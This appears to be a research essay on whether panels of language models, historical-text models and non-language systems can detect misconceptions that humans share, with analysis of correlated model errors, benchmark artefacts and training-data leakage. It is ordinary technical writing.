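The adjustment for difficulty can hide shared misconceptions, so its result doesn't show that the models' errors are nearly independent. Jo and colleagues estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a misconception that every model repeats looks like a very hard question. They also treat each combination of question and option as a separate item, so the appeal of a popular wrong option counts as part of its difficulty. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations between them shrank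 to noise. The correlations reappeared as they added models from other developers that succeeded on items OpenAI's models had failed.

Jo and colleagues also prove that for any pattern of joint successes and failures, a flexible enough description of question difficulty makes the models look independent. Excess agreement therefore depends on how the analyst defines difficulty and which models are in the sample. If every model in the sample learned from the same human text, no model can show that a question was easy for anyone without the misconception.

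### A panel model and its shared-error floor

Liu models a panel of M members with three numbers. The mean accuracy of the members is a. The correlation between the errors of two members is ρ. The last number, s, is what Liu calls the shared-misconception rate, the probability that a member who is wrong gives the one wrong answer that other members also tend to give. The model generates the answers to each question in three steps:

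1. Draw a number p, the probability that each member gets this question right. The draws come from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with mean a. A higher ρ spreads the draws further apart, so that more questions are either very easy or very hard.
2. Let each member be right with probability p, independently of the others.
3. Give each wrong member the shared wrong answer with probability s, and otherwise a wrong answer that nobody else gives.

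The shared-error floor is the probability that all M members give the shared wrong answer. With k = 1/ρ − 1,

floor = s^M × the product, for j from 0 to M − 1, of [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j)

The product is the chance that everyone is wrong, and s^M is the chance that they are then all wrong in the same way.

For three models with a = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, k = 1 and the product is 0.2/1 × 1.2/2 × 2.2/3. The factors are the probabilities that the first model is wrong (0.2), that the second is wrong if the first is (0.6), and that the third is wrong if the first two are (0.73). All three are therefore wrong on 8.8% of questions, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. The floor is 0.125 × 8.8%, or about 1.1%, if s = 0.5, and 0.729 × 8.8%, or about 6.4%, if s = 0.9. For yes/no questions s is always 1, so the floor is 8.8%.

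Because s is a single average, the formula can greatly underestimate the floor for large panels. Suppose half the questions have a wrong answer that every failing model gives (s = 1) and the other half have no such answer (s = 0). The average is 0.5, but the floor for three models is 4.4% instead of the 1.1% the formula gives. For ten models the formula gives 0.003%, while the true figure is 1.7%. Even this example understates the floor for misconceptions, because the beta distribution implies that some model will eventually answer each question correctly. A question that no model can get right stays in the floor however many models are added.

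Liu measured the floor for a panel of four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) and compared it with the formula, and with a version that allows several shared wrong answers per question:

| Benchmark | Measured floor | Formula, one shared wrong answer | Formula, several |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |
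| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 4.0% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 3.0% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 14.3% | 41.1% | 15.5% |

Chance alone can't explain MMLU-Pro's high floor, because four models choosing at random among a question's nine wrong options would all agree only once in 729 times. But a fixed list of options does concentrate errors. Four models that make different mistakes in an open-ended calculation can write four different numbers, while on a list each must choose an option that looks reasonable, and there may be only one or two. In Liu's data, about three-quarters of the wrong answers on MMLU-Pro fell on the most popular wrong option. The panel's majority answer was also wrong on more than half of the questions, which left a lot of room for joint errors.

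The GPQA floor comes from six of the 198 questions, and Liu examined each of them. On two, the models were right, but the grading program failed to recognise the wording of their answer. On another, all four models gave an energy per mole instead of per gram. On a fourth, all four identified the right molecule but left out details of its three-dimensional arrangement. On an astronomy question, the models linked a spectral line to its usual source rather than to the colder gas given in the answer key. On the last, a particle-accelerator problem, they all made the same modelling assumption. Liu regards the four genuine errors as shared conventions or heuristics, which seems fair, but a preference for moles over grams is not a false belief about the world. At most two of the 198 questions look like human misconceptions, so "shared-misconception rate" is too strong a name for s.

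### Gains in mathematics and smaller gains elsewhere

Using several models works very well in mathematics. Liu had Qwen3-235B write twelve solutions to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. The model's most common answer was right on 36.7% of the problems. Picking the solution whose answer other models also reached raised this to 56.7%, the highest score possible from those solutions. The difference is only six problems, but there was also a gain of 7 points on the 674 OlympiadBench problems. On MATH-500, all four models in the panel agreed on 85% of the problems, and their shared answer was right 99.5% of the time. Unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro.

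Using different models from one developer made errors less correlated, and using models from different developers reduced the correlation further, but by less. Averaged over five benchmarks, the correlation was 0.68 between repeated samples of one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 between models from different developers. On three of the five, errors were slightly more correlated between models from different developers than between the Qwen models.

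In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the average model scored about 75%. The vote therefore removed more than a third of the average model's errors, and it beat all but four of the models. Because it did worse than the best single model, the paper concludes that voting doesn't help and that the models fail together. That conclusion is too strong, since someone without an answer key would not know which four models beat the vote.

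The paper also argues that the models collectively know the answers, because at least one of them was right on 98.4% of the questions. But with four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

Almost all the models answered the ten most-missed questions incorrectly, but none of these errors obviously reflects a false belief that Colombians hold. Two questions asked about a resolution whose text the models had not received. One depended on a court ruling from after the models' training data ends. Two had "both" or "none" as the correct option, which models tend to avoid, and one had a misprinted option that read "thirty percent (10%)". The others were ambiguous, or depended on details or disputed doctrine.

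#### Estimates with no popular answer

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, studied Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that nobody can look up directly. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 10 is off by 2, and they split each error into three parts:

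error = the model's overall bias + its average deviation on this question + the variation of this particular answer

Averaging many answers removes only the last part, which was small. For the typical model, the deviation tied to the question made up 90.6% of the variation in its errors. Averaging thirty answers from one model therefore reduced the error by only 1.7% compared with a single answer. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

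Combining answers from different models helped a little more than combining answers from one model. Errors correlated at 0.59 between single answers from two different models and at 0.91 between two answers from the same model. By the standard formula N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of answers and ρ is the correlation, thirty answers are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones for different models and 1.1 for the same model. Mixing five models of similar accuracy lowered the error by 6.6% compared with teams of a single model, but none of 4,928 mixtures significantly beat a team of the most accurate model. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families.

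All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at about two million. People's judgements of magnitude also drift towards the middle of a range. However, the models' tendency to do this explained only 17% of the question-level error in the typical model, and the remaining error still correlated strongly between models. Fortuna and Bertalanič do not name a cause. Similar training text, the way the questions are written and mistakes in the answer key would all make errors correlate, although removing the 5.5% of questions with suspicious keys made little difference. People hold no confident opinion about most of these quantities, so it seems unlikely that the models were repeating misconceptions.

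In a further test, the models saw one another's answers and revised their own. After two rounds, the spread within a team of five had fallen by 93%, but the question-level error had hardly changed. Agreement among candidates that have seen each other's answers is thus even weaker evidence of truth than agreement they reach separately. These were mostly small models with little room to reason, and larger ones might do better.

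#### Teams that misread the same player

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) tests stronger models using the cooperative card game Hanabi. Players give each other hints about their cards, and the researchers secretly assigned each player one of two conventions for interpreting hints. Language models read a transcript of the opening rounds and inferred every player's convention. The relevant measure is how often all three observers of a player were wrong about that player's convention, because then no teammate could correct the error.

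For players who had received a hint, the error rate fell from 32% with GPT-5.4-mini to 11% with Claude Opus 5.5. The probability that three copies of the model were all wrong fell only from 16% to 9%, whereas with independent errors it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. All three copies of Opus shared most of its remaining errors.

In teams of three different Claude models, all three were wrong together only about 7.5% of the time, even though those models were less accurate on average than Opus. Beaumaster and Schrater compared how often this happened with the predictions of a statistical model that accounts only for each player's difficulty and each model's accuracy. Three copies of Opus were wrong together 1.66 times as often as predicted, while the mixed teams matched the prediction almost exactly. Mixing models removed the shared errors specific to one model, but not the errors on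 players who were difficult for every model.

Books don't contain popular opinions about which convention a Hanabi player was secretly assigned, so the remaining joint errors can't be copies of a human belief about the answer. People also tend to get the same hard items wrong. In one set of labelled photographs, three people were all wrong about the same image 39 times as often as they would have been if their errors had been independent.

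### Agreement that the test itself creates

Some shared errors are unrelated to a question's content. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models get right or wrong together. One would expect such groups if a model lacked a piece of knowledge that several questions require.

Ali first asked single models the same questions up to 100 times. A model's knowledge doesn't change between passes, so if some questions tended to be answered correctly in the same passes, the procedure had to be the cause. Ali found no such groups when every answer had its own random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), but clear groups appeared when all questions in a pass shared a seed. A random draw that pushed the model towards "B" on one question did the same on others, so it got questions whose correct answer was "B" right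 together. Giving all questions in a pass the same worked examples had a similar effect, and one model copied the examples' answer letters.

Ali then compared 24 models on 500 exam questions and found one strong grouping that general ability did not explain. To test whether it came from the questions' content or the answer letters, Ali reordered the options so that each correct answer appeared at A, B, C and D in turn. The grouping followed the letter, and much of it came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. Without this test, an analyst could easily have mistaken the grouping for a shared gap in knowledge.

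The remedy is to count a question as correct only if the model gets it right with the correct answer in each of the four positions. A model that guesses with a fixed preference for some letter then has at most a 1 in 256 chance of passing. After this correction, only a marginal grouping remained, and it depended largely on near-duplicate models, such as two successive releases of Llama.

The Hanabi experiment also showed this kind of preference. For players who had received no hint, most of the models' answers named convention "A", which was listed first. When Beaumaster and Schrater swapped the definitions under the two labels, the preference mostly stayed with the label. Tests of candidate truth features need the same precaution. If "true" always comes first in the prompt, models from several developers may all favour it, and their agreement would be no better evidence than the agreement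 among microscopists who saw the mesosome.

Two results suggest that some wrong options attract many models because of their content, not only their letters. Ali's test can't detect two models choosing the same wrong option, because it records only whether answers are right. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed which options 189 models chose on 31,554 questions, and separated a preference for certain positions from the attraction of particular options. Its method predicted unseen answers better than methods that record only right and wrong, so the choice of wrong option carries information. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found in an exploratory check that two of three Claude models shared confident wrong answers with OpenAI's models more often than expected by chance.

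### Errors that survive a change of model

Suppose three developers train models with different architectures on the text in the libraries of 1882. One model overlooks the word "not" in a question, another favors whichever answer comes first, and the third failed to learn a table of boiling points that the other two learned well. Each error is peculiar to one model, so comparing its answers with the other two models' answers exposes the error. The gains in mathematics come from catching errors of this kind.

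All three models also get a long calculation of a comet's orbit wrong, because none of them can carry it out, and all three say the aether exists. They may all agree in both cases, but only the aether error came from people, so a shared error alone does not prove human origin. Hard questions, missing documents, tempting answer options, answer keys and prompt formats can make separately built models fail together. The studies of leaderboards, law, estimates and card games did not record what people believed about each question. The comparison with students' wrong answers did have such a record, but found only a modest resemblance between the models' errors and the students', and BrainBench found that models and experts struggle with different questions.

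In terms of the odds rule, a new model mostly lowers e. It also lowers f for misconceptions whose correction appears in the training text, because one model may have learned a correction that another missed. It can lower f too if it is capable enough to infer a correction from evidence in the text. If the text contains neither the correction nor such evidence, the new model can't correct the error, even if it has a different architecture or developer. Kim and colleagues suggest that separate networks may come to represent text in similar ways, which would make the shared error even more likely.

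Running the whole panel on matched misconceptions and controls could separate the causes. If the models erred together more often on the misconceptions than on the controls, and gave the same wrong answers as people, that would be good evidence that the errors came from human belief. None of these studies made that comparison.

*JuryProbe* (2026) defines a false consensus as a case where every judge on a panel accepts the same corrupted claim. When the risk of this is high, it checks claims against a trusted reference. This should catch errors that the models share, unless the reference contains them too. A trusted physics reference from 1882, for example, would have described the aether as a fact.

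## Different training corpora

If a misconception runs through the training text that models share, training on different text might remove it, but changing the architecture or the developer can't. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that language models encode as consistency with most of the examples in their training data. If so, training on a corpus in which most examples state something different should produce a truth feature that marks different falsehoods as true. Whether this would expose a given misconception depends on whether the people who wrote the new corpus also hold it.

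### Period, community and everyone

English, French and German physicists of 1882 all accepted the aether, so a French corpus from that year would repeat the mistake, while one from fifty years later would mostly correct it. Other mistakes are regional. Many South Koreans, for example, have believed that sleeping in a closed room with an electric fan running can kill, a belief that is rare elsewhere. Some mistakes have had almost no dissenters anywhere.

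| Who holds it | Example | Text that could expose it | Text that would repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People of one period | Light needs an aether (1882) | Later text | Text of that period in other languages |
| One community | A running fan can kill a sleeper | Text from other communities | More text from the same community |
| Nearly everyone | The Sun circles the Earth (before 1500) | Later text only | Almost everything written at the time |

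No later text exists yet to correct the misconceptions that nearly everyone holds today, but older text helps when it predates the mistake. Around 1900, some doctors blamed scurvy on tainted tinned meat, although naval surgeons had prevented it with lemon juice a century earlier. A model trained on the older medical books could have contradicted the newer theory.

A corpus can also expose a mistake without containing the right answer, as long as it is wrong in a different way from another corpus. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, mention that writers in the early twentieth century often explained beri-beri, a nutritional deficiency, as a fungal disease. Suppose doctors in another country blamed damp air instead. A candidate from each corpus would score its own corpus's theory as true and the other as false, so a panel containing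 both candidates would flag both theories.

A corpus that never mentions the misconception that sleeping with a fan on can be fatal is less useful than one that corrects it. Without that correction, a model might still infer from its general knowledge of fans that the claim is false, or its truth feature might give a score near 0.5.

### Random errors and consistent ones

The kind of mistake a model absorbs from its training text therefore matters. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, the errors were coherent because a single false rule generated all the wrong solutions to problems of a given type.

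The usual way to measure a model's preference is to compare the probability it assigns to the correct solution with the probability of one wrong solution. This is biased whenever an error can take several forms. Suppose a model gives 50% to the correct solution and spreads the other 50% evenly over ten wrong ones. It has no preference between right and wrong, but the correct solution beats any single wrong one by 50% to 5%. Krestnikov therefore adds up all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced:

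share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over every possible wrong solution]

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in the training text would score exactly 50%, however many forms the errors take.

| Parameters | Random errors: share | Random errors: against one wrong solution | Coherent errors: share | Coherent errors: share at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
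| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solutions held 59.0% of the probability against random errors, a real but modest preference. The biased comparison would have made this preference look three times as large. Small models assign some probability to solutions that never occurred in training, so their low shares don't show that they preferred errors. Even a small model trained only on correct solutions scored just 64.1% on a similar test.

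The correct solutions had no advantage against the coherent rules at any size. Their shares ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, below 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter texts are more probable. The difference between random and coherent errors persisted in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, where the share was 56.6% for random errors and 49.3% for coherent ones.

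An earlier version of the paper relied on a different experiment, which Krestnikov has since withdrawn as evidence. It gave each type of problem several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. Models preferred the correct solution in 47% of pairwise comparisons with one rule and 79% with two. The second rule produced this increase only by splitting the wrong answers between two rules, so the increase is not evidence that models favour truth once errors become hard to predict. The neutral share was almost unchanged, at 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two.

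One exception is a coherent rule that added a fixed number to the first multiplication in a solution and left the remaining steps correct. The correct solutions held 55.6% against this rule at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. Perhaps the rule was easier to reject because the rest of each solution still followed ordinary arithmetic, much as the models of Slocum and colleagues could recognise an inverse cube law of gravity as false because it clashed with the rest of their physics.

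Another experiment varied how easily the model could predict the wrong answer. When one digit of the problem determined the error, the correct share at 474 million parameters was 43.4%, compared with 54.9% when the error was random. The correct solution still had more probability than the particular wrong solution used in the corpus (65.1% against 34.9%), so the model may have become less confident in general rather than favoring the wrong solution.

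The aether resembles a coherent rule more than a random slip, because anyone who accepted it could predict what a physics book would say about light, heat or the motion of the Earth, and the answers fitted together. Coherent errors have more influence when they are common, and a settled misconception is usually in the majority. When coherent errors made up 60% of Krestnikov's corpus, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. Random errors had much less influence. Even when they outnumbered correct solutions four to one, models preferred the correct solution in 36.1% of pairs, well above the 20% that frequency alone would give.

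More text of the same kind should help a model overcome misprints and careless mistakes, but not a false theory that everyone shared. To overcome a shared false theory, the model needs new text that makes the theory less common or less consistent with the rest of what it learns.

These experiments measure the probabilities of outputs, not truth features in activations, and nearly all of them concern school-style maths. Krestnikov also replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, turning every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo". Models chose the original paragraph in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they did not filter out that error either. But a consistent swap of names never conflicts with an experimental result, unlike the aether theory, which did in 1887 when Michelson and Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the aether. Coherence alone does much to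 keep these models from filtering out a falsehood, but it remains open how much it helps when the same text reports results that contradict the falsehood.

### Models trained only on old text

The most direct way to study a period's mistakes is with a historical-text model, which is trained only on text from before a chosen date. Prompts that ask a modern model to pretend do not reliably remove later knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), and the role-playing models of Sturgeon and colleagues mostly kept their modern truth representations. Fine-tuning works better but still leaves modern traces. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens gave experts one authentic passage from 1905–1914 and three written by models. The experts picked the authentic passage 56% of the time and the output of a model fine-tuned on the period 30% of the time.

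The largest documented model trained on historical text is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens dating from 1700 to 1913. Alex Liu (*Lüshi-1840*, 2026) trained a Classical Chinese model with 983 million parameters on 12,262 books selected as written before 1840.

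#### Keeping later text out

A scanned book can carry a modern introduction, a library stamp or the wrong date. Levine and colleagues built a filter to remove documents containing anachronistic strings of words, but it missed some later material. An early version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed his legislation, and the current version has some knowledge of the Second World War and the United Nations.

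Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to serials. A library may file every volume of a journal under the year of the first, so a volume from the 1960s can carry a Victorian date.

The Chinese books had no publication dates. Liu first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This rule placed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty because his surname matched the dynasty's name. In the second attempt, a modern language model dated the books from their titles, catalogue categories and opening characters, and further rules deleted paragraphs with telltale names and dates.

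One of two common checks on the finished model compares its surprisal, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, for events before and after the cutoff. Surprisal should be higher for the later events if the training data didn't cover them. Liu measured surprisal on old chronicles and divided it by a modern model's surprisal, to adjust for some passages being harder to predict than others. Lüshi-1840's ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820, while the ratio for modern models barely changed.

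For the other check, Luo and colleagues asked several models 1,744 questions about specific historical events. The main version of TypewriterLM showed knowledge of 0.6% of the events after its cutoff, and the chat version of talkie 0.9%. These low figures are only mildly reassuring, because the models also knew few of the earlier events. When answers also had to include the correct year, TypewriterLM got 6.2% of the pre-cutoff questions right and talkie 34.5%.

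Neither check is sensitive to small leaks. Liu searched the cleaned Chinese corpus for signs of late text that the cleaning rules had not used, and found prefaces from the 1840s, colophons from as late as 1928, probably four books written after 1840, and 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor of a medical classic. The tests run on the model had revealed none of this.

#### What the models get wrong

A model with a training cutoff of 1930 can have the outlook of an earlier period. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that when 100 copies of talkie's chat version were asked the year, the median answer was around 1860. In one conversation, the model identified the current president as James Buchanan and his expected successor as Lincoln. The essay attributes this partly to the etiquette books and letter-writing manuals used for chat training.

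talkie mixes beliefs from many decades, including ones that contradict each other. A theory that was orthodox in 1850 and abandoned by 1920 may be the majority or minority view in its corpus, and the corpus's cutoff date doesn't determine which.

These models also give fluent answers on topics their training data doesn't cover. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model that explained Bitcoin through the ritual jades of the Zhou dynasty. When asked whether a cat could be emperor, it answered yes and then discussed filial piety. A confident answer from such a model is therefore poor evidence that people of the period held the belief, and that evidence has to come from the books themselves.

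### Testing label-free methods on abandoned beliefs

A historical-text model, unlike a modern one, can be tested on misconceptions that we can now identify but that its training text had not corrected. CCS or ICM should label some of these misconceptions false if it found truth in such a model, and label them true if it found human belief. No published study appears to have run a label-free method on a historical-text model. Sturgeon and colleagues came closest, writing suitable statements but testing them on modern models playing historical figures.

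Their statements include four useful categories, with 120 examples of each for every figure:

| | People then accepted it | People then rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| True | Control | Misconception |
| False | Misconception | Control |

The false statements that people accepted and the true ones that they rejected give an estimate of f. The true statements that they accepted and the false ones that they rejected give an estimate of e. Using both kinds of misconception matters because a candidate that tends to label everything "false" would look resistant to error if it were tested only on false statements that people accepted.

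A good test could proceed as follows:

1. Choose beliefs that people overturned only after the model's cutoff. The aether is a poor choice for talkie, since its text runs for 25 years after Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity. The claim that continents stay in place is better, because most geologists of the 1920s still held it.
2. Write all the statements in the language of the period. Luo and colleagues rewrote a modern test of everyday reasoning in nineteenth-century prose, and TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. A candidate might otherwise reject a true statement just because it sounds modern.
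3. Check that a probe trained with labels can separate the control statements. If it can't, the model is too weak for the test to mean anything.
4. Run the label-free method without labels on a mixture of all four categories, then calculate f and e.
5. Repeat the procedure on a matching model trained on modern text.

Step 5 is already possible because Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same architecture and amount of computation but on text from the web. Both models can be downloaded from the talkie page on Hugging Face. Running the method on the twin tests whether it works when the training text does contain the corrections.

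Suppose both models have an e of 0.1 and people are wrong on 10% of questions. If the twin has an f of 0.1, its agreement lowers the chance of error to 1.2%. If talkie's f is 0.9, its agreement leaves the chance at 10%, which would mean the method had found the beliefs of the period and the twin's success depended on published corrections. If talkie's f is 0.5, its agreement lowers the chance to 5.8%. That would be exciting because it would suggest that a label-free method can sometimes get beyond what most writers believed.

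Krestnikov's results suggest that f will be high for beliefs that were systematic and dominant. I expect f to be lowest for beliefs like the idea that continents don't move, since text from the 1920s also contains Alfred Wegener's arguments for drift, such as matching fossils on opposite shores of the Atlantic. Sorting the statements by how much contrary evidence was in print would show whether a method picks up such evidence or only follows the majority view.

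A low f would need checking, because a few leaked documents could supply the corrections. Liu's audit shows that tests on the model can miss leaks that small, so the check would require searching the training text for each correction. This is easier for TypewriterLM, whose corpus Luo and colleagues have released, than for talkie, whose Hugging Face page lists no public datasets.

Both the base and chat versions of talkie have drawbacks. Levine and colleagues used Claude, a modern model, to judge the chat version's answers and hold practice conversations with it, so the chat version may have picked up modern ideas. The base version avoids this problem, but it answered only 2.9% of the questions about pre-cutoff events correctly. A probe on its activations might recover knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers.

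Researchers could also use the same models to test Burns's proposal to keep the candidate that is confident where people have no view. They could apply the confidence test to questions about discoveries made after 1930, on which people then had no view, and check whether the candidates that pass also reject the misconceptions in theories since abandoned.

### Other languages and filtered text

Levine and colleagues point out that today's models all learn from the web, directly or through text that other models generated, so it is hard to tell which of their tendencies come from human culture in general and which from the web. Training separate models on Korean, Portuguese or Arabic text would be one way to find out.

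Such models should be most useful for misconceptions that stay within a community. If a Korean model labels the claim that fans are dangerous as true and a Portuguese model labels it as false, at least one of them is wrong, so the claim is worth checking. A single multilingual model is a weaker substitute because its training data mixes the communities together. It may still represent their views separately, since Mahbub and colleagues used ICM to recover the majority opinions of different countries from one model.

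Using corpora in different languages does little to guard against mistakes that spread between languages. Publishers translate textbooks, news agencies supply the same story to papers in many countries, and scientists everywhere read the same journals. A false result in a leading medical journal could reach every one of these corpora within a year. If a Korean model and a Portuguese model agree on a claim, that is good evidence that the claim isn't a local superstition, but poor evidence that it isn't a mistake shared by scientists internationally.

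The existing historical-text models offer little variety of this kind. About 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from Harvard Library's collections, and talkie's text is mainly English. Lüshi-1840 differs from talkie in both language and period, so if the two disagreed, we could not tell which difference was responsible.

Filtering changes one part of a corpus and keeps the rest fixed. A small, well-chosen change can have a large effect on one subject and almost none on others. Liu trained two small models on the same Chinese corpus, but added court records and other books from after the cutoff to one model's text, increasing it by 2.7%. Both models predicted text about events up to the 1810s equally well. From the 1820s, where the added records begin, the model without them predicted less well, and its measured surprise was 10 to 20% higher for events from the 1840s onwards.

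Researchers could use this to see what a belief depends on by removing the passages that affirm it and retraining. But a systematic belief would be hard to remove. If they deleted every sentence asserting that the aether exists from an 1882 corpus, it would still contain optics textbooks that calculate the aether's stiffness and poems that mention it in passing. Deleting those too would remove much of the period's physics.

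It may be more useful to take modern text, delete every passage that debunks a chosen set of myths, and train a model on the rest. The training text would then never correct those myths, and the model would be more capable than any trained on old books. Unlike implanted facts, the myths would appear in ordinary human writing. Leakage is again a problem, because a correction can be as short as a sarcastic aside and is easy to miss.

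### The price of different text

Training a small historical model takes little money or computing time. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens put the cost of GPT-1914, a model with 774 million parameters, at $1,440, and Lüshi-1840 took 21 hours to train on one processor. Good text is harder to get. Software has to convert page images of old books to text, and in tests by Levine and colleagues, models trained on the raw output learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

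The resulting models are weak for their size:

| Model | Parameters | Text up to | Easy school science questions | Everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 30.3% | 25.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 2019 | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 65.9% |

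Luo and colleagues ran both tests on the base versions. Guessing would score about 25% on each. The unfamiliar modern wording accounts for part of the gap. Still, TimeCapsuleLLM, the model whose cutoff is closest to the 1882 example, scored barely better than chance and got none of the questions about events before its cutoff fully right. A label-free search in its activations might not find any truth feature. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* found that a truth direction not tied to particular words emerges slowly and only with enough training.

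*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows both a benefit and a drawback of training on period text. Its questions have answers taken from texts of 1831 to 1930. When the answer a model assigned the highest probability counted as its choice, talkie was correct on 44.0% of the knowledge and inference questions and its modern twin on 34.1%, so the change of training text made a clear difference. But when the models had to write their own answers, talkie's chat version passed on only 22.6% of these questions, while GPT-6 Astra, whose training text includes later writing about the period, passed on 96.1%.

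A weak model can still be worth adding to a panel, like the eleventh candidate in the odds example. If a model trained on different text has f = 0.4 and e = 0.45, its agreement with a human answer lowers the chance that the answer is wrong from 10% to 7.5%. But it would also dispute 465 of every 1,000 human answers, and only 60 of those would be misconceptions.

Many of the other 405 would be mistakes that came from the new text. A model trained on books from 1913 may reject the true cause of beri-beri because those books attributed the disease to a fungus, and its training text will contain nothing about antibiotics or DNA. Models trained on historical text will therefore raise mostly false alarms when used to check present-day claims. Text from other living communities should work better because it can be modern and still differ in its local mistakes, but it will share the misconceptions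 that nearly everyone alive holds.

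## Systems trained on something other than language

Photographs, sensor readings and protein sequences don't come from people's opinions in the way that text does. A network can learn from them by predicting one part of the data from the rest, such as a hidden patch of a photograph or the next reading from a thermometer. A prediction is right if it matches the actual data. A candidate truth feature from such a network could have a low belief-following rate, f, even on mistakes that nobody has corrected. Whether it does depends on how much human belief the data contain and on how anyone gets the network to assess a statement.

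### Where human belief still enters

| Training signal | What decides the right answer | Where a belief can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled photographs | A person's label | The label |
| Unlabelled photographs | The rest of the picture | What people choose to photograph |
| Instrument readings | The next reading | Calibration and filtering |
| Protein sequences | The rest of the sequence | Rules for what counts as a gene |
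| Simulated environments | The simulator's next state | The theory in the program |
| Self-play in a game | The result under the rules | The rules and the scoring |

Human misconceptions enter these systems most directly through labels, because a network learns any mistake that the labellers share, just as a probe fitted with labels does. Beliefs can also determine which data exist. Biologists long assumed that very short stretches of DNA were unlikely to be genes, so their gene-finding software commonly ignored any with fewer than 100 codons, the three-letter units that specify amino acids. A network trained on the resulting protein databases would see few of the small proteins that cells make. Expectations can also affect which instrument readings are trusted. In the 1980s, NASA's software flagged very low ozone readings over Antarctica as suspect because nobody expected values that low.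 A network trained only on unflagged readings would have missed the ozone hole.

A simulator can pass on a false theory in full. If the physicists of 1882 had been able to program a simulation of light, they would have included an aether. A network trained in that simulation would predict the aether's effects perfectly. Its f on questions about the aether would be close to 1, even though it had never been trained on text.

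### AlphaGo Zero and a network trained on human games

The board game Go allows an unusually clean comparison because its rules settle who won. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the winner, v. Training repeats three steps:

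1. In each position, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, guided by the network. This search usually finds better moves than the network alone, and it produces new move probabilities, π.
2. The program chooses moves using π until the game ends, then applies the rules to find the result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
3. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term shrinks as the predicted winner approaches the actual one, and the second as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search.

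For comparison, the researchers trained a network with the same architecture on games between amateurs. They used the same loss, except that the human player's move replaced the search probabilities and the first term had only a hundredth of the weight. They then tested the networks on professional games:

| | Human games | Self-play, 3 days | Self-play, larger network, 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
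| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

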